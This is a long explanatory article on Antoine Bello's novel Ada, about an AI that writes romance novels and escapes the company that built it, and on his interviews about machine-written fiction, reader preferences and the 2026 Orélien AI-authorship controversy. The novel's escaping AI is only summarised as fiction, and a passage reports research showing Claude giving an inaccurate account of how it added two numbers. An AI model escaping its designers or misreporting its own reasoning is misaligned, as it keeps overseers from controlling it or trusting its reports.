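# Antoine Bello's interviews on artificial intelligence, machine creativity and human control

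## Antoine Bello, the novel Ada and the interviews

Antoine Bello is a French-American novelist, born in Boston in 1970, who writes in French and has lived in the New York area since 2002. His novel *Ada*, which the Paris publisher Gallimard brought out in 2016, is about an artificial intelligence (AI) that writes romance novels and vanishes from the company that made it. Bello has since publicly discussed the book's ideas, above all whether a program can write fiction and whether anybody will want to read it. He gave his fullest account on a podcast in early 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, which could write stories on request.

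### Career

Bello came to AI from fiction and business. His first book, the story collection *Les Funambules*, appeared in 1996, and his first novel, *Éloge de la pièce manquante* (*The Missing Piece*), in 1998. Meanwhile, he co-founded Ubiqus, which sells services to meeting organisers, and sold it in 2007. He told Thomas Gauthier, the host of the 2023 podcast, that he had run a company for fifteen years and then written full time for another ten.

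He is best known for the *Falsificateurs* trilogy (2007, 2009 and 2015). It follows a young Icelander, Sliv Dartunghuver, as he climbs the ranks of a secret international organisation that falsifies reality and rewrites history, according to *Ada*, a notice from the New York bookshop Albertine for a talk with Bello. The second volume, *Les Éclaireurs*, won the Prix France Culture-Télérama in 2009. The trilogy matters here mainly because it shaped what journalists asked him. After the 2016 American election, they were more interested in fake news than in his novel about a program that writes romances.

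In 2021 Bello started The Population Project, a non-profit organisation that tries to list the full name, date of birth and place of birth of every living person. By the time he spoke to Gauthier, it took up most of his working time. He had written twelve novels and talked about being a writer in the past tense. His views on machine-written fiction are a little easier to take at face value because he no longer depended on his next novel for a living. He said he still invested in start-ups, partly to keep in touch with new technology. He called himself very modest on the subject of AI, claiming only to have read a lot and thought about it for the novel.

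### The novel

The December 2016 bulletin of the Société de Lecture, a library in Geneva, gives the fullest short account of the plot (Société de Lecture, 2016). Frank Logan is a police inspector in Palo Alto, California, who investigates missing persons cases. Most involve girls who have fallen into prostitution, and he goes after their pimps. The president of the Turing Corporation, a Silicon Valley company, summons him because an employee called Ada has disappeared. Ada turns out to be a very advanced AI that the company programmed to write romance novels. Ada's disappearance costs the company money and puts its trade secrets at risk.

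Logan has no idea how to look for a missing program. Then Ada, which has escaped, contacts him, and much of the book consists of their conversations. They discuss how to write a novel that sells 100,000 copies, how artificial intelligence relates to human intelligence, and what happens to democracy if programs can write novels, newspaper articles and speeches. These are exchanges between characters, paraphrased by a reviewer, and are not evidence of Bello's own views.

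The French paperback's blurb, reproduced in Les libraires' *Ada* (2018), emphasizes the mystery more. Ada disappeared from a sealed room. It talks, jokes and detects emotions. Its makers wanted it to write romances, but it wants to win a Pulitzer Prize, the American award for journalism and literature. The English blurb, in Apple Books' *Ada* (2018), adds the detective story's central doubt. Logan is so shaken by what he learns about the powers and dangers of technology that he starts to wonder whether anyone should find Ada at all. That edition is an e-book from September 2018, and its listing names Bello himself as the publisher.

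Bello told Gauthier that Ada's creators had given it the objective of publishing a romance novel that would reach at least 100,000 readers. A few minutes later, he gave the figure as 100,000 copies. The slip is natural in conversation, but readers and copies are different measures, and the difference matters if a machine will follow the objective to the letter.

### What programs could write in 2016

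No program of 2016 could have done Ada's job. Software did write for the public, mostly by inserting figures into sentences that people had prepared, as in the company earnings reports the Associated Press had been publishing since 2014. Neural networks, which learn patterns from examples, could produce grammatical sentences but soon became incoherent. In June 2016 the American writer and programmer Ross Goodwin released *Sunspring*, a short film made with the director Oscar Sharp. A neural network trained on science-fiction screenplays wrote the script, in which one line rarely follows from the last.

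People had been asking for some time whether software could write novels. Las Vergnas (2009), in *Un logiciel pourrait-il écrire des romans ?*, updated a dossier that had first appeared as the afterword to *Romanesque 2.0*, a French novel of 2007. The afterword's title referred to software soon winning the Prix Goncourt, France's best-known literary prize, a French precedent for Ada's aim of winning the Pulitzer. Closer to when Bello was writing, Anderson (2015), in *Le robot romancier*, a BBC Culture article that a French blog reposted the following year, discussed the question alongside broader hopes and fears about AI. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, then at Google, was predicting that computers would outsmart the cleverest human by 2029, and Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had just signed an open letter calling for responsible development.

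Programs had produced whole books long before *Ada*. *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, which its publisher credited to a program called Racter, came out in 1984, and every November since 2013, programmers taking part in an event called NaNoGenMo had written code that generates a 50,000-word "novel". In an interview carried by the French publisher Les presses du réel, the literary scholar Alexandre Gefen nevertheless singles out 2018 as the year of *1 the Road*, which was written by another of Goodwin's programs and passes for the first novel with an AI as its author. Expectations were still low enough in 2020 that Lebrun and Audet could open *L'intelligence artificielle et le monde du livre*, a Quebec white paper on AI and the book world, by joking that their writing system had not yet written a novel but had sent its publisher a series of emails promising to finish very soon.

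The American company OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It runs on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Such models depend on the transformer, a network design that dates from 2017, so Bello cannot have modelled Ada on anything like ChatGPT. He compared the two in 2023, in hindsight, so the comparison is weak evidence of what he foresaw while writing the novel.

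### The interviews

Bello's public conversations and talks since 2015 cover much besides AI. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, interviewed him because he had been giving it his royalties. The Montreal daily *Le Devoir* and the online magazine *Slate.fr* wrote about him in connection with fake news. Ohio State's notice, *Antoine Bello* (2016), advertised a lecture on what it means to be a writer today. AI is the announced or actual subject of two other conversations, at the Albertine bookshop and on Gauthier's podcast.

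| Date | Outlet or host | With | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 September 2015 | Wikimedia Foundation blog | the foundation | Wikipedia and Bello's royalties |
| 6 October 2016 | Ohio State, lecture | no interviewer | The novelist's work and creative process |
| 19 January 2017 | *Le Devoir* | Fabien Deglise | The American election and Bello's fiction |
| 25 January 2017 | Albertine, New York | Maurin Picard | *Ada*, AI and the basis of human creativity |
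| 4 September 2017 | *Slate.fr* | Jacques Besnard | Fake news and the trilogy |
| Date not established | OVH, a French web host | Hugo Bonnafé | The digital revolution; Wikipedia as a public service |
| Early 2023 | *Remarquable*, podcast | Gauthier | Reason, AI and fiction, The Population Project |

French radio and newspapers presumably interviewed Bello when *Ada* came out, and those interviews would be the best guide to what he meant by the book. Without them, his earliest dated remark on AI is from January 2017. Only the *Remarquable* conversation can be read in full. The quotable text for the Albertine evening is the bookshop's publicity, and Bonnafé's interview has no firm date, so the views Bello gives in it cannot be tied to a particular time.

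Even Albertine's publicity needs to be read with care. The bookshop's January 2017 calendar lists the talk for Wednesday the 25th at 7 p.m., in English. Albertine also posted a nearly identical notice for a talk in French, so either the plan changed or Bello and Picard, a New York correspondent for *Le Figaro* and other papers, held the conversation twice. Both notices have Bello remarking that we made computers to think like humans, then reversing the idea. The notice for the French talk quotes him asking, "what if humans were thinking like computers?" The one for the English talk doesn't put the question in quotation marks, and its wording is "began to think" instead of "were thinking".

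The small change alters the idea. The first version is about how people already think, while the second is about a habit they might pick up from their machines. Only the first fits what Bello told Gauthier six years later, so the quoted version is more trustworthy. He said he had started *Ada* wondering what would happen when people taught computers to think, and finished it a year later convinced that people think like computers.

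AI takes up a modest part of Bello's conversation with Gauthier on *Remarquable*, which lasted a little over an hour and is not a programme about AI or books. Gauthier teaches at EM Lyon Business School, where he holds a chair in strategy for the Anthropocene, the proposed geological epoch in which human activity presses against the limits of the planet. Each guest puts three questions to an imaginary oracle, picks some landmarks from history, and describes how he or she acts in the world. Bello's first question was whether the world is moving towards more reason or less, and his third was who gains from the secrecy of civil registers. His second was about AI, and asked whether the public could get excited about a creation without a creator. Gauthier then asked whether writers and machines might work together, as Garry Kasparov had tried in chess after losing to IBM's Deep Blue. Bello's reply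 moved from his own habits at the keyboard to free will.

The transcript is undated, but the two men very probably spoke between late January and the middle of March 2023. Bello complained about the French debate on pensions and described a government making concessions day after day in the hope of getting its bill through the National Assembly. Élisabeth Borne's government presented that reform on 10 January 2023 and forced it through without a vote on 16 March, under article 49.3 of the constitution. Bello spoke as if the outcome were still open. He also mentioned a recent film that had caused an uproar, about the war in the Vendée, the royalist rising of the 1790s. This was almost certainly *Vaincre ou mourir*, which opened in French cinemas on 25 January 2023. Bello's remarks that *Ada* was six or seven years old and The Population Project two also fit these dates, though they would not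 be enough to establish them alone. Bello spoke as a resident of the United States, but neither man mentioned where they were recording.

The transcript is software-generated and gets names wrong. Ada appears as "Adar" and "Adda", and ChatGPT as "Chad Gepetti" and "Chad J. Petty". "Chad J. Petty" appears where Bello is inventing names under which a program might publish its novels, so a reader unaware of these errors could easily mistake it for one of his inventions.

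The speaker labels are worse. Bello is "Speaker #2" for the first part of the conversation and "Speaker #0" for the rest, while the announcer opens the episode as #0 and closes it as #2. Bello's label changes in the middle of an answer, just after he says that we think like computers and just before he asks whether two people with the same brain and the same experiences could ever decide differently. Anyone relying on the labels would attribute his argument to two different people.

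## Whether a machine can write a novel

### The writer at the keyboard

On *Remarquable* in early 2023, Bello told Gauthier that he enjoyed the research, the synopsis and even the editing of a novel, but dreaded the drafting so much that he needed strict discipline to sit down to it. His synopsis was so detailed that on any given day he knew which character would question which and what they would tell each other, but he still had to find the sentences.

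Bello described what he considered before typing the first sentence of a chapter, which he said must always be strong. A writer in the noir tradition would open with the weather, such as clouds gathering over San Francisco. A writer in the manner of Jean-Patrick Manchette, the French crime novelist who described what people did but not what they felt, would have a man walk out and slam the door of his Peugeot 504. Bello would choose whichever opening better suited the character and the rest of the book.

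Bello then turned to individual words, such as how to describe a car in bad shape. He rejected *pourrie* (roughly "crummy") because, although a novel can contain the word, it was wrong for what he wanted here. He might try *déglinguée* ("falling apart") or write that the car had seen better days. If nothing satisfied him, he went to a list of synonyms, which he remarked ChatGPT would have done from the start and far more easily. Last, he checked usage. Perhaps nobody said *déglinguée* any more, or the story took place in the 1970s, when people seldom said it.

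Bello noticed that he was reasoning like a computer, or at least the way he would probably have programmed an algorithm to do the job, and he called this the great revelation of writing *Ada*. He had started with a question about teaching computers to think and became convinced that "nous pensons comme des ordinateurs" ("we think like computers"). By 2023 he saw a thousand examples of this a day.

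That dates his change of mind to 2016 at the latest, but the only evidence is his own memory some seven years later. The publicity for his January 2017 talk at Albertine still presents the idea as a question. This is poor evidence that his view became firmer between the talk and that later recollection, because a question attracts an audience better than a thesis does.

Italo Calvino was already speculating about literature as a combinatorial process in 1967, as Gefen recalls in *Machines à écrire* (2024). Bello's own model was Jorge Luis Borges, whose story "The Library of Babel" imagines a library of every possible book of a fixed length. Bello told Gauthier that two of its volumes might tell the same story, except that on page 142 a character's hat is black in one and brown in the other. He didn't connect the library with his keyboard, but the two ideas are similar, since choosing *déglinguée*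 over *pourrie* also means choosing one possible book over another.

The argument is circular, though. If a novelist writes down how he believes he chooses words, and a programmer turns that into software, the software will resemble the novelist. Smart's *Intelligences artificielles et littératures superficielles* (2023) mentions a similar attempt in romance fiction. In the 1980s the American Scott French developed software to imitate the bestselling novelist Jacqueline Susann. But nobody gave ChatGPT a procedure for describing a worn-out car, so whether Bello thinks like that kind of computer depends on how it picks its words.

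### How a language model picks its words

François Fleuret, who heads the machine learning group at the University of Geneva, compared ChatGPT both to monkeys hitting keys at random and to an extremely gifted mimic, in Nota's *Le robot qui valait un milliard de singes* (2023). The mimic is the better comparison, because the program's choices are far from random. Bousenna, in *L’empreinte de la cyberlittérature*, asked ChatGPT for a scene in a kebab shop that the Chilean novelist Roberto Bolaño never wrote. The program cut the request into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A language model then computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, according to how well that token would follow the text so far. It converts the scores into probabilities:

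P(next word) = e^(score of that word / T) ÷ the sum of e^(score / T) over all candidate words

T is a setting called the temperature. Suppose the program is choosing a word to describe Bello's car and has three candidates: *pourrie* with a score of 2, *déglinguée* with 1 and *cabossée* ("dented") with 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. Halving the temperature raises *pourrie* to 87%, and doubling it lowers *pourrie* to 51%. The program picks a word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and recalculates the scores for the next word.

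Gefen shows how temperature affects a whole passage. He twice asked GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, what literature is. The lower temperature produced a dialogue that kept returning to an art with no profession, bank account or clients. The higher one produced a scene in which a nervous man scratches his head, throws out his arms and talks about survival.

Some of this closely resembles how Bello writes. He weighs candidate words against what he has already written, and the formula in effect does the same. He also checks whether *déglinguée* belongs in the 1970s, and the formula's scores similarly shift if the preceding pages read like a novel of that decade. The same applies to writing like Manchette. Gefen thinks language models excel at imitation because their probabilities amount, up to a point, to a writer's style.

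But *pourrie* was the word that came easily, and Bello rejected it. Much of the work in his example is refusing the obvious word, which a program at low temperature would nearly always choose. This limits the program less than it seems to, because the obvious word depends on the context. After two hundred pages of careful prose, the most likely word may well be a careful one. Companies also train their models further on people's ratings of the answers, so the scores a model gives to words no longer reflect only how often those words appear.

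Bello's synopsis seems to mark a bigger difference, although the formula could plan ahead even while picking one word at a time. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic examined the computations inside a Claude model as it completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". They found activity corresponding to "rabbit", the word that would end the second line, before the model had produced any of that line. When they suppressed this activity, the model wrote a different line, ending in "habit". Planning a rhyme is much simpler than planning the plot of a novel.

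Revision also separates human novelists from language models less clearly than it once did. A model can't go back and delete a word while generating text, but many current models write plans and trial versions before they answer, and a user can always feed a draft back and ask for improvements.

Purpose is harder for a machine to match. Bello turned down *pourrie* because of what he wanted to do, whereas Ada's objective came from its creators. Smart's essay attributes the art less to the machine than to the person who gives it orders. The American science-fiction writer Ted Chiang estimates that a ten-thousand-word story involves something like ten thousand choices, while someone who types a hundred-word prompt has made about a hundred. "Dilution of intention", from the title of his interview with Erickson (2025), *Artistic Context, GenAI, and the Dilution of Intention*, is a good name for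 the worry. It's an objection to calling the result art, and it leaves open whether a program could produce a novel that people enjoy.

### Whether Bello can know how he writes

Bello's evidence is what he noticed about his own thinking, and people are often wrong about why they choose things. In the classic study of this, *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but none of them mentioned position when asked for their reasons. Bello may likewise have settled on *déglinguée* because he had read it that morning, and thought of the period as a reason afterwards.

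Lindsey and colleagues found a similar gap in Claude. When it added 36 and 59, one set of computations estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had reached 95, its output described the school method of carrying the one. People and computers do seem alike in this respect, but the similarity doesn't support Bello's argument.

Bello could reasonably reply that Nisbett and Wilson doubted that people can observe the causes of their choices, but accepted that people know a good deal about what passes through their minds. Most of what he reported is of that second kind: a word occurred to him, he rejected it, and he opened a list of synonyms. Some of these steps would also leave traces on paper. So there is reason to believe him when he says he searches among options and tests them, even if he was recalling this years later.

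He can't observe why *pourrie* came to mind before the other words, or what made it feel wrong. A language model uses scores for those steps. Introspection therefore supports a modest version of his claim, that a novelist's conscious work at the keyboard resembles a procedure one could program, but it can't show whether the rest of his brain works like ChatGPT.

### From computers to free will

Bello went straight from "we think like computers" to determinism, the view that a person's make-up and past experience fix their every decision. He asked Gauthier whether two people with the same "hardwiring" and exactly the same experiences could decide differently. He said nobody can run the experiment, even with twins, but he was convinced that a different decision was almost impossible. He returned to the idea later when discussing climate politics, saying that anyone born in an opponent's country,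 with the same education, would probably hold the opponent's views.

Bello drew from this a great empathy for addicts, sex offenders and others who struggle all their lives with impulses that "mostly" overwhelm them. He said he chose the word "mostly" on purpose, because he hoped that some free will remained. He is therefore nearly a determinist.

The keyboard example gives this conclusion little support. It shows a man comparing words for reasons, which he could do whether or not his past had already fixed the outcome. The comparison with computers doesn't settle the question either. Bello had said a few minutes earlier that ChatGPT gives a different answer to a repeated question. The variation comes from the random draw at each word, so two identically trained copies of a program can produce different stories from the same prompt. A determinist can answer that the random numbers are another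 input, and that fixing them too will make the program repeat itself, apart from small rounding effects in the hardware. But nobody knows whether brains contain anything comparable, and it would be odd to call chance free will.

Bello looks for freedom in whatever wiring and experience don't determine. Many philosophers, known as compatibilists, instead think people act freely when they act on their own reasons and nobody forces them, even if their past made those reasons inevitable. Compatibilism would give Bello most of what he hoped for. On this view, he was free when he rejected *pourrie* because the word didn't suit his purpose, and a twin with the same history who also rejected it would be just as free. His sympathy for addicts would also still make sense, since their impulses override their own reasons.

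### The forecast and what followed

Bello thought people were right to marvel at how easily ChatGPT made up simple stories. In early 2023, he had no doubt that programs would very soon write longer stories and "one day" whole novels. He believed another program had already written longer stories. His forecast was more about length than quality.

Keeping a long story coherent was harder for programs than producing enough text. Smart cites a report from February 2023, about when Bello was speaking, that books written with ChatGPT were already flooding Amazon. Yushi Bai and colleagues found in *LongWriter* (2024) that models able to take in 100,000 tokens struggled to write more than about 2,000 words in one go, largely because their training included few longer answers. The researchers had a model draw up a plan, like the synopsis Bello relied on, with a length for each part, and then write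 the parts in order. Models trained on the results could write more than 10,000 words.

In 2025, research moved on to chapters of novels. In *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, Alexander Gurung and Mirella Lapata gave a model a summary of the story so far, notes on the characters and a short synopsis of the next chapter. They trained it to reason about what the chapter needed before writing it, and rewarded reasoning that made the real author's chapter more predictable. Human judges preferred the resulting chapters to those of untrained models on almost every measure. The task closely resembles Bello's morning at the desk, when he has decided the scene but still has to find the sentences. The study is weaker evidence of whether a model can invent a plot, since the plots came from published books.

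By November 2026, the Paris publisher Robert Laffont had announced a novel that began as a machine-generated first draft, according to Jonniaux's *Robert Laffont va publier un premier roman écrit à l'IA* (2026). If a first draft counts, Bello's "one day" prediction came true in less than four years.

### Writers working with machines

Gauthier brought up Kasparov and asked whether a writer and a machine could together make something that neither could make alone. Bello thought they fairly obviously could in non-fiction, because so much of the work is research. He knew that users had caught ChatGPT getting facts wrong and that it couldn't reach recent web pages, but he expected this to improve. OpenAI began connecting it to the web within months.

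Bello said that fiction was more difficult, and he never explained how a novelist and a program might share the work. His own habits suggest that the novelist could plan and edit while the program writes the draft. He loved planning and editing but hated drafting, which is the part a language model does most readily. Robert Laffont's novel divides the work in roughly this way.

Some writers were less hesitant about fiction. The artist Grégory Chatonsky finished *Internes*, a novel co-written with an AI, in June 2020. In *Peut-on lire un roman co-écrit avec une IA ?*, he recalls feeling that it opened up new possibilities for narrative, although he thinks the machine only brings out what human writing already contained. In the Centre Pompidou's *I use artificial intelligence because I want to write the best book*, the American novelist James Frey was equally open about using AI for a novel,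 *FOURSEVENTYSIX*. Frey was 53 at the time, so the interview dates from within about a year of Bello's.

Such openness is still unusual enough to make news. *Quand un écrivain admet utiliser l’IA, en toute transparence* (Fortin-Gauthier, Volpato and Théroux, 2026) contrasts the French author Sébastien Bailly, who readily admits to using AI, with Thélyson Orélien. Orélien's publisher announced that it had found evidence of AI in the writing of his novel (Fabris, *Thélyson Orélien a utilisé l'IA pour écrire son roman*, 2026).

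## Whether readers will want a novel that has no author

On *Remarquable* in early 2023, Bello chose to ask the oracle whether the public could get excited about "une création sans créateur" (a creation without a creator). Bailly's openness and Orélien's trouble both bear on this question. Bello told Gauthier that it was one of the first that occurred to him while working on *Ada*, and added practical questions about how anyone would put such books on the market and who would read them.

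### Asking Ada twice

Bello had noticed that ChatGPT answers a repeated question differently the second time, as if another person had replied. He imagined Ada doing the same, writing a romance that will sell 100,000 copies at the press of a button, then a different one when asked again the next day. Bello called this the opposite of a creator, because he was convinced that a real novelist writes the same romance every time. The characters change a little, but the themes, the obsessions and the ways people treat each other come back.

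Bello thought these obsessions made writing interesting. Novelists write to find out who they are. Some readers recognise themselves in the result, even if they lack the talent to express it, and sharing the novelist's view of the world for 100 or 1,000 pages carries them away. He didn't think AI would offer anything like that.

His own books fit this fairly well. The *Falsificateurs* trilogy is about an organisation that makes up reality, and *Ada* is about a program that makes up love stories. But the claim is hard to refute, because "obsession" is vague enough that a determined critic could find one linking almost any two novels.

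Bello had taken a rather different view earlier in the same conversation, when he told Gauthier that a good story finds an audience once it exists, in a sort of capitalism where the best stories spread like viruses. He thought it deeply stupid to advertise films as based on real events, since he judged a story first on its merits as fiction. Anyone who judges stories that way shouldn't much mind whether a person wrote them. The two views are compatible if a good story wins a novelist's first readers and the novelist's obsessions bring them back for the next book, but Bello didn't make that argument.

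The contrast with the machine is even weaker. Bello said ChatGPT's second answer differed in form, but not necessarily in message or facts. The same message in a new form is close to what he thought human novelists produce.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured how much language models repeat themselves. They collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests of the sort people send to chatbots. Another program turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, which let the researchers score any two answers for similarity. Answers paired at random scored between 0.1 and 0.2, and identical answers would score 1. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the Chinese company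 Alibaba wrote the same motto, word for word, for a self-help page.

Ada's two romances might therefore have more in common than Bello supposed, but the evidence is weaker than those figures suggest. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) pointed out that any two answers to the same request will look alike, since they share a subject and often a format. They examined pairs that expressed different ideas and found that 20% to 32% also scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so shared subject and format don't seem to explain all the similarity. Neither team gave the requests to people, so we can't tell from their results whether the models repeat themselves more than novelists do.

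In the original study's most memorable example, models asked for a metaphor about time mostly answered with a river. When Schaeffer and colleagues tried 15 newer models, the river turned up in 80.5% of 750 answers. But time drew some of the least varied answers of the twelve subjects they tested, and changing the instructions reliably increased the variety.

A habit like this isn't quite an obsession in Bello's sense, because an obsession sets one novelist apart from the rest. If nearly every model compares time to a river, the comparison gives readers no reason to prefer Ada to another program. But these answers were all short. A program makes far more choices when it writes a whole novel, and the research doesn't show whether its second novel would return to the themes of its first.

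### Derek Williams and Marie Collins

Bello thought one way around the lack of an author was to invent one. ChatGPT could become "Derek Williams" and write noir novels, while another partition of it became "Marie Collins" and wrote romances. Somebody would then build a whole story and profile around each.

Two technically fairly easy methods could give Marie Collins some recurring concerns. A user can instruct a language model to keep to the same themes and style, or a company can fine-tune a separate copy, which means training it further on a chosen body of writing.

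Publishers have long sold novels under the names of invented authors. The American detective stories about Nancy Drew have appeared since 1930 under the name Carolyn Keene, which the Stratemeyer Syndicate invented to cover a succession of hired writers. In France, Romain Gary, who had already won the Goncourt, invented a novelist called Émile Ajar, got a relative to play him in public, and won the prize again in 1975. Readers happily followed both names, correctly assuming that a human being had written the books.

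Bello didn't say whether readers would know that Marie Collins wasn't a person. If they didn't, her publisher would depend on a secret that one leak could expose. If they did, they would have to care about an author's obsessions while knowing that the author didn't exist.

Bello admitted that he didn't know whether readers would accept a novel with no author. He told Gauthier that even after all his reading on the subject, he didn't understand parts of it and couldn't yet predict how empathy between a person and a program would develop.

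### What readers prefer when nobody tells them

The best evidence on what readers prefer when they don't know who wrote a text comes from *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025). The researchers asked graduates of American creative writing programmes to write excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors, including Annie Ernaux and Salman Rushdie, and gave ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the same instructions. They also fine-tuned ChatGPT separately on the complete works of each of 30 of these authors.

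Of the judges, 28 had the same training as the human writers and 516 were college-educated general readers. Each saw one human and one machine excerpt, without being told which was which, and chose the one that was better written or more faithful to the author's style. The table shows how often they chose the machine's excerpt.

| Readers | Judging | Models with instructions only | ChatGPT fine-tuned on the author |
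|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Quality | 27% | 58% |
| Trained writers | Style | 29% | 74% |
| General readers | Quality | 57% | 70% |
| General readers | Style | 51% | 80% |

The last column gives the study's own estimates. For the other models, the study reports odds ratios. Because readers had to pick one of two excerpts, an odds ratio of R means that they picked the machine's excerpt √R ÷ (1 + √R) of the time. For example, the trained writers' odds ratio for quality was 0.13, or about 27%.

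General readers, who are much closer to Ada's intended public, slightly preferred the machine's prose even before fine-tuning. They hardly agreed with each other, though, so the averages combine very different tastes. The trained writers objected more, partly because of the clichés, but changed their minds after fine-tuning removed many of the clichés.

This counts against the idea that readers will feel the absence of an author. It's less damaging to Bello than it first appears, because the machine did best after training on everything that one particular person had published. Readers may have been enjoying Ernaux's obsessions at second hand. They also can't tell from 450 words whether a writer will return to the same themes in the next book, which is what Bello thought kept readers loyal.

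Blind tests also don't address Bello's question, which was about readers who know that a book has no author. They can't show how many people would have changed their minds on learning where an excerpt came from. Choosing between two excerpts also takes far less commitment than enthusiasm in Bello's sense, which means paying for a novel, spending several evenings on it and looking out for the next one.

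### The accusation against Thélyson Orélien

In September 2026, an anonymous accuser claimed that a machine had written *C'était ça ou mourir* ("It was that or die"), a novel already selling in large numbers in France. The book, by the Haitian-Canadian writer Thélyson Orélien, draws on exile and migration between Haiti and Quebec. Grasset published it in France and Boréal in Quebec.

Jonniaux (2026) reports in *Polémique* that the accusation came on 21 September, a few hours after the book won the Fnac bookselling chain's novel prize. An X account called "Balance ton Claude" (roughly "Report your Claude") alleged that Orélien had written the text "presque intégralement en IA" (almost entirely with AI), as quoted in *Thélyson Orélien, de "phénomène littéraire" à polémique sur l'IA* (Bock, 2026).

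An analysis by Pangram, a program that estimates whether a text came from an AI, seemed to support the charge. Yaktu's *Le Goncourt retire « C’était ça ou mourir » de sa sélection* (2026) reports that Pangram's designer had no doubt that the novel contained AI writing, but acknowledged that the method was statistical and left some uncertainty. When Chakrabarty and colleagues used Pangram, it caught 97% of the excerpts that models wrote from instructions alone and never flagged a human one, so its result deserves some weight. But those were short excerpts in English, and a positive result on a French novel can't show what the author asked a program to do. Pangram also missed 97% of the excerpts from fine-tuned models, so a negative result wouldn't have ruled out AI writing.

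On 25 September the Académie Goncourt dropped the book from its first selection of sixteen novels. It said it wanted to protect the prize's integrity and promote literature written by women and men, and that the novel was "selon toute vraisemblance" (in all likelihood) very largely the product of an AI. Boréal suspended Orélien's promotional tour the same day because the Montreal newspaper *La Presse* had found that a column he published in 2013 was almost entirely a lightly altered translation of an article from *The Philippine Star*.

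24matins' *Thélyson Orélien nie l’IA dans son roman, mais admet des plagiats* (2026) summarises Orélien's detailed reply of 13 October. He said that no sentence of the novel came from a machine, though he might have used tools for research, for instance on foreign idioms. He said he started the book in autumn 2017, finished a first draft in 2019, and then cut scenes and reworked characters. If so, the first draft predates ChatGPT, but the later revisions may not. He admitted the old plagiarism and apologised for it without reservation. He also complained of threats and racist harassment.

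Eight days later, Orélien's publisher, Boréal, said it would not reprint the novel or publish anything else by him. Its statement, in La Télé's *Thélyson Orélien a utilisé l’IA dans son roman, selon son éditeur* (2026), cites new evidence that he had used AI in the writing process after repeatedly assuring the company that he had not. According to Nacer's *Affaire Thélyson Orélien* (2026), Boréal had collected all the working versions and commissioned an outside analysis, which found traces of AI tags in the files' metadata.

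*Cette fois, il ne s'agit plus d'un score* (Legouge, 2026) rightly notes that such traces don't yet show exactly what the AI did. A writer might leave them by generating a chapter, or perhaps by pasting in a paragraph that a chatbot had spell-checked. If the analysis is sound, it contradicts Orélien's assurances to Boréal. It may also contradict his October statement, depending on what the tags were attached to. The original accusation, that a machine wrote nearly all of the novel, remains unproven.

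The bestselling novelist Marc Levy defended Orélien on the radio and called the anonymous account racist, as RTL's *Tout repose sur la confiance avec l'auteur* (2026) records. Kalache (2026), in *Monde du livre*, sees institutions protecting their authority at an author's expense, and a history of people being too quick to suspect that Black intelligence is a swindle. These objections are reasons to be careful about how the suspicion arose and spread, but they don't explain the metadata.

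The sales bear most directly on Bello's question. Readers bought nearly 65,000 copies in six weeks, and sales peaked after the accusations, according to RTL's *Si le livre est bon, on s'en fout* (2026). The title, part of a quotation, means that if the book is good, nobody cares how it was written. The sales total is about two-thirds of Ada's objective.

Those sales don't show that readers want a novel without an author. Some people must have bought the book out of curiosity, to make up their own minds, or to support a man they thought was being persecuted. They also bought it before Boréal announced what it had found. Most importantly, *C'était ça ou mourir* had a very visible author, whose own life resembled its subject. If the accusation were true, we would learn that readers can love a machine's prose when they believe a person wrote it, much as they loved Ajar. We would learn nothing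 about machine-written novels if it were false, only how quickly a writer can lose his place on a prize list because of a suspicion.

### Publishers who say so in advance

Robert Laffont's novel is a cleaner test because the publisher has announced its origins. Jonniaux reported the plan on 5 November 2026, two weeks after Boréal's statement. Readers who buy the novel will know that a machine produced the first draft, so nobody can later accuse the publisher of hiding it. The announcement doesn't show how readers will react, and early sales may be misleading too, since the first novel of its kind attracts people who would never buy a second. If a person reworked the draft, the novel also has a human author in part, so it only partly tests Bello's question.

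Archimag's *C'était ça ou écrire avec l'IA* (2026) described the Prix Pascal a month after the Orélien affair began. The prize will reward the best work that a person and an AI have written together. Prizes normally give readers a name to look for, and this one will still give them a human name. Publishers and juries seem to be moving towards openly shared authorship, which Bello didn't consider when he invented Derek Williams.

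### Leclair's objection

The French writer Bertrand Leclair thinks the debate starts from a mistaken premise. In March 2025 the weekly *Le Nouvel Obs* set Hervé Le Tellier, who won the Goncourt in 2020, against an AI. It printed one short text by Le Tellier and two by the program, each about 3,000 characters long. Le Tellier was amazed by what he read, and the magazine called the match surprising and terrifying in its headline.

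In *Ce qu'écrire veut dire (au temps de l'IA)*, Leclair (2026) argues that people are afraid of the wrong thing. He first published the piece in February, months before anyone accused Orélien. He was most struck that the literary act itself, by which he means reading as well as writing, had disappeared from the coverage. He thinks AI doesn't threaten the need for literature. If it threatens anything, it threatens a publishing industry that has come to treat a novel as a story somebody has to tell.

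Bello is on both sides of this argument. His capitalism of stories, in which the good ones spread by themselves, is the idea that Leclair attacks. But when Bello told Gauthier that people write to find out who they are, he was describing writing as something that matters regardless of the story it produces, and a machine with better plots would not replace that.

Leclair's objection is strongest for readers who go to a novel for that encounter with another person. Many romance readers may simply want a good love story, and Ada's makers wanted to reach only 100,000 of them. Leclair thinks AI could threaten romance publishing, so he seems, if anything, more willing than Bello to believe that Ada would find readers.

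## Whether an AI could escape its designers

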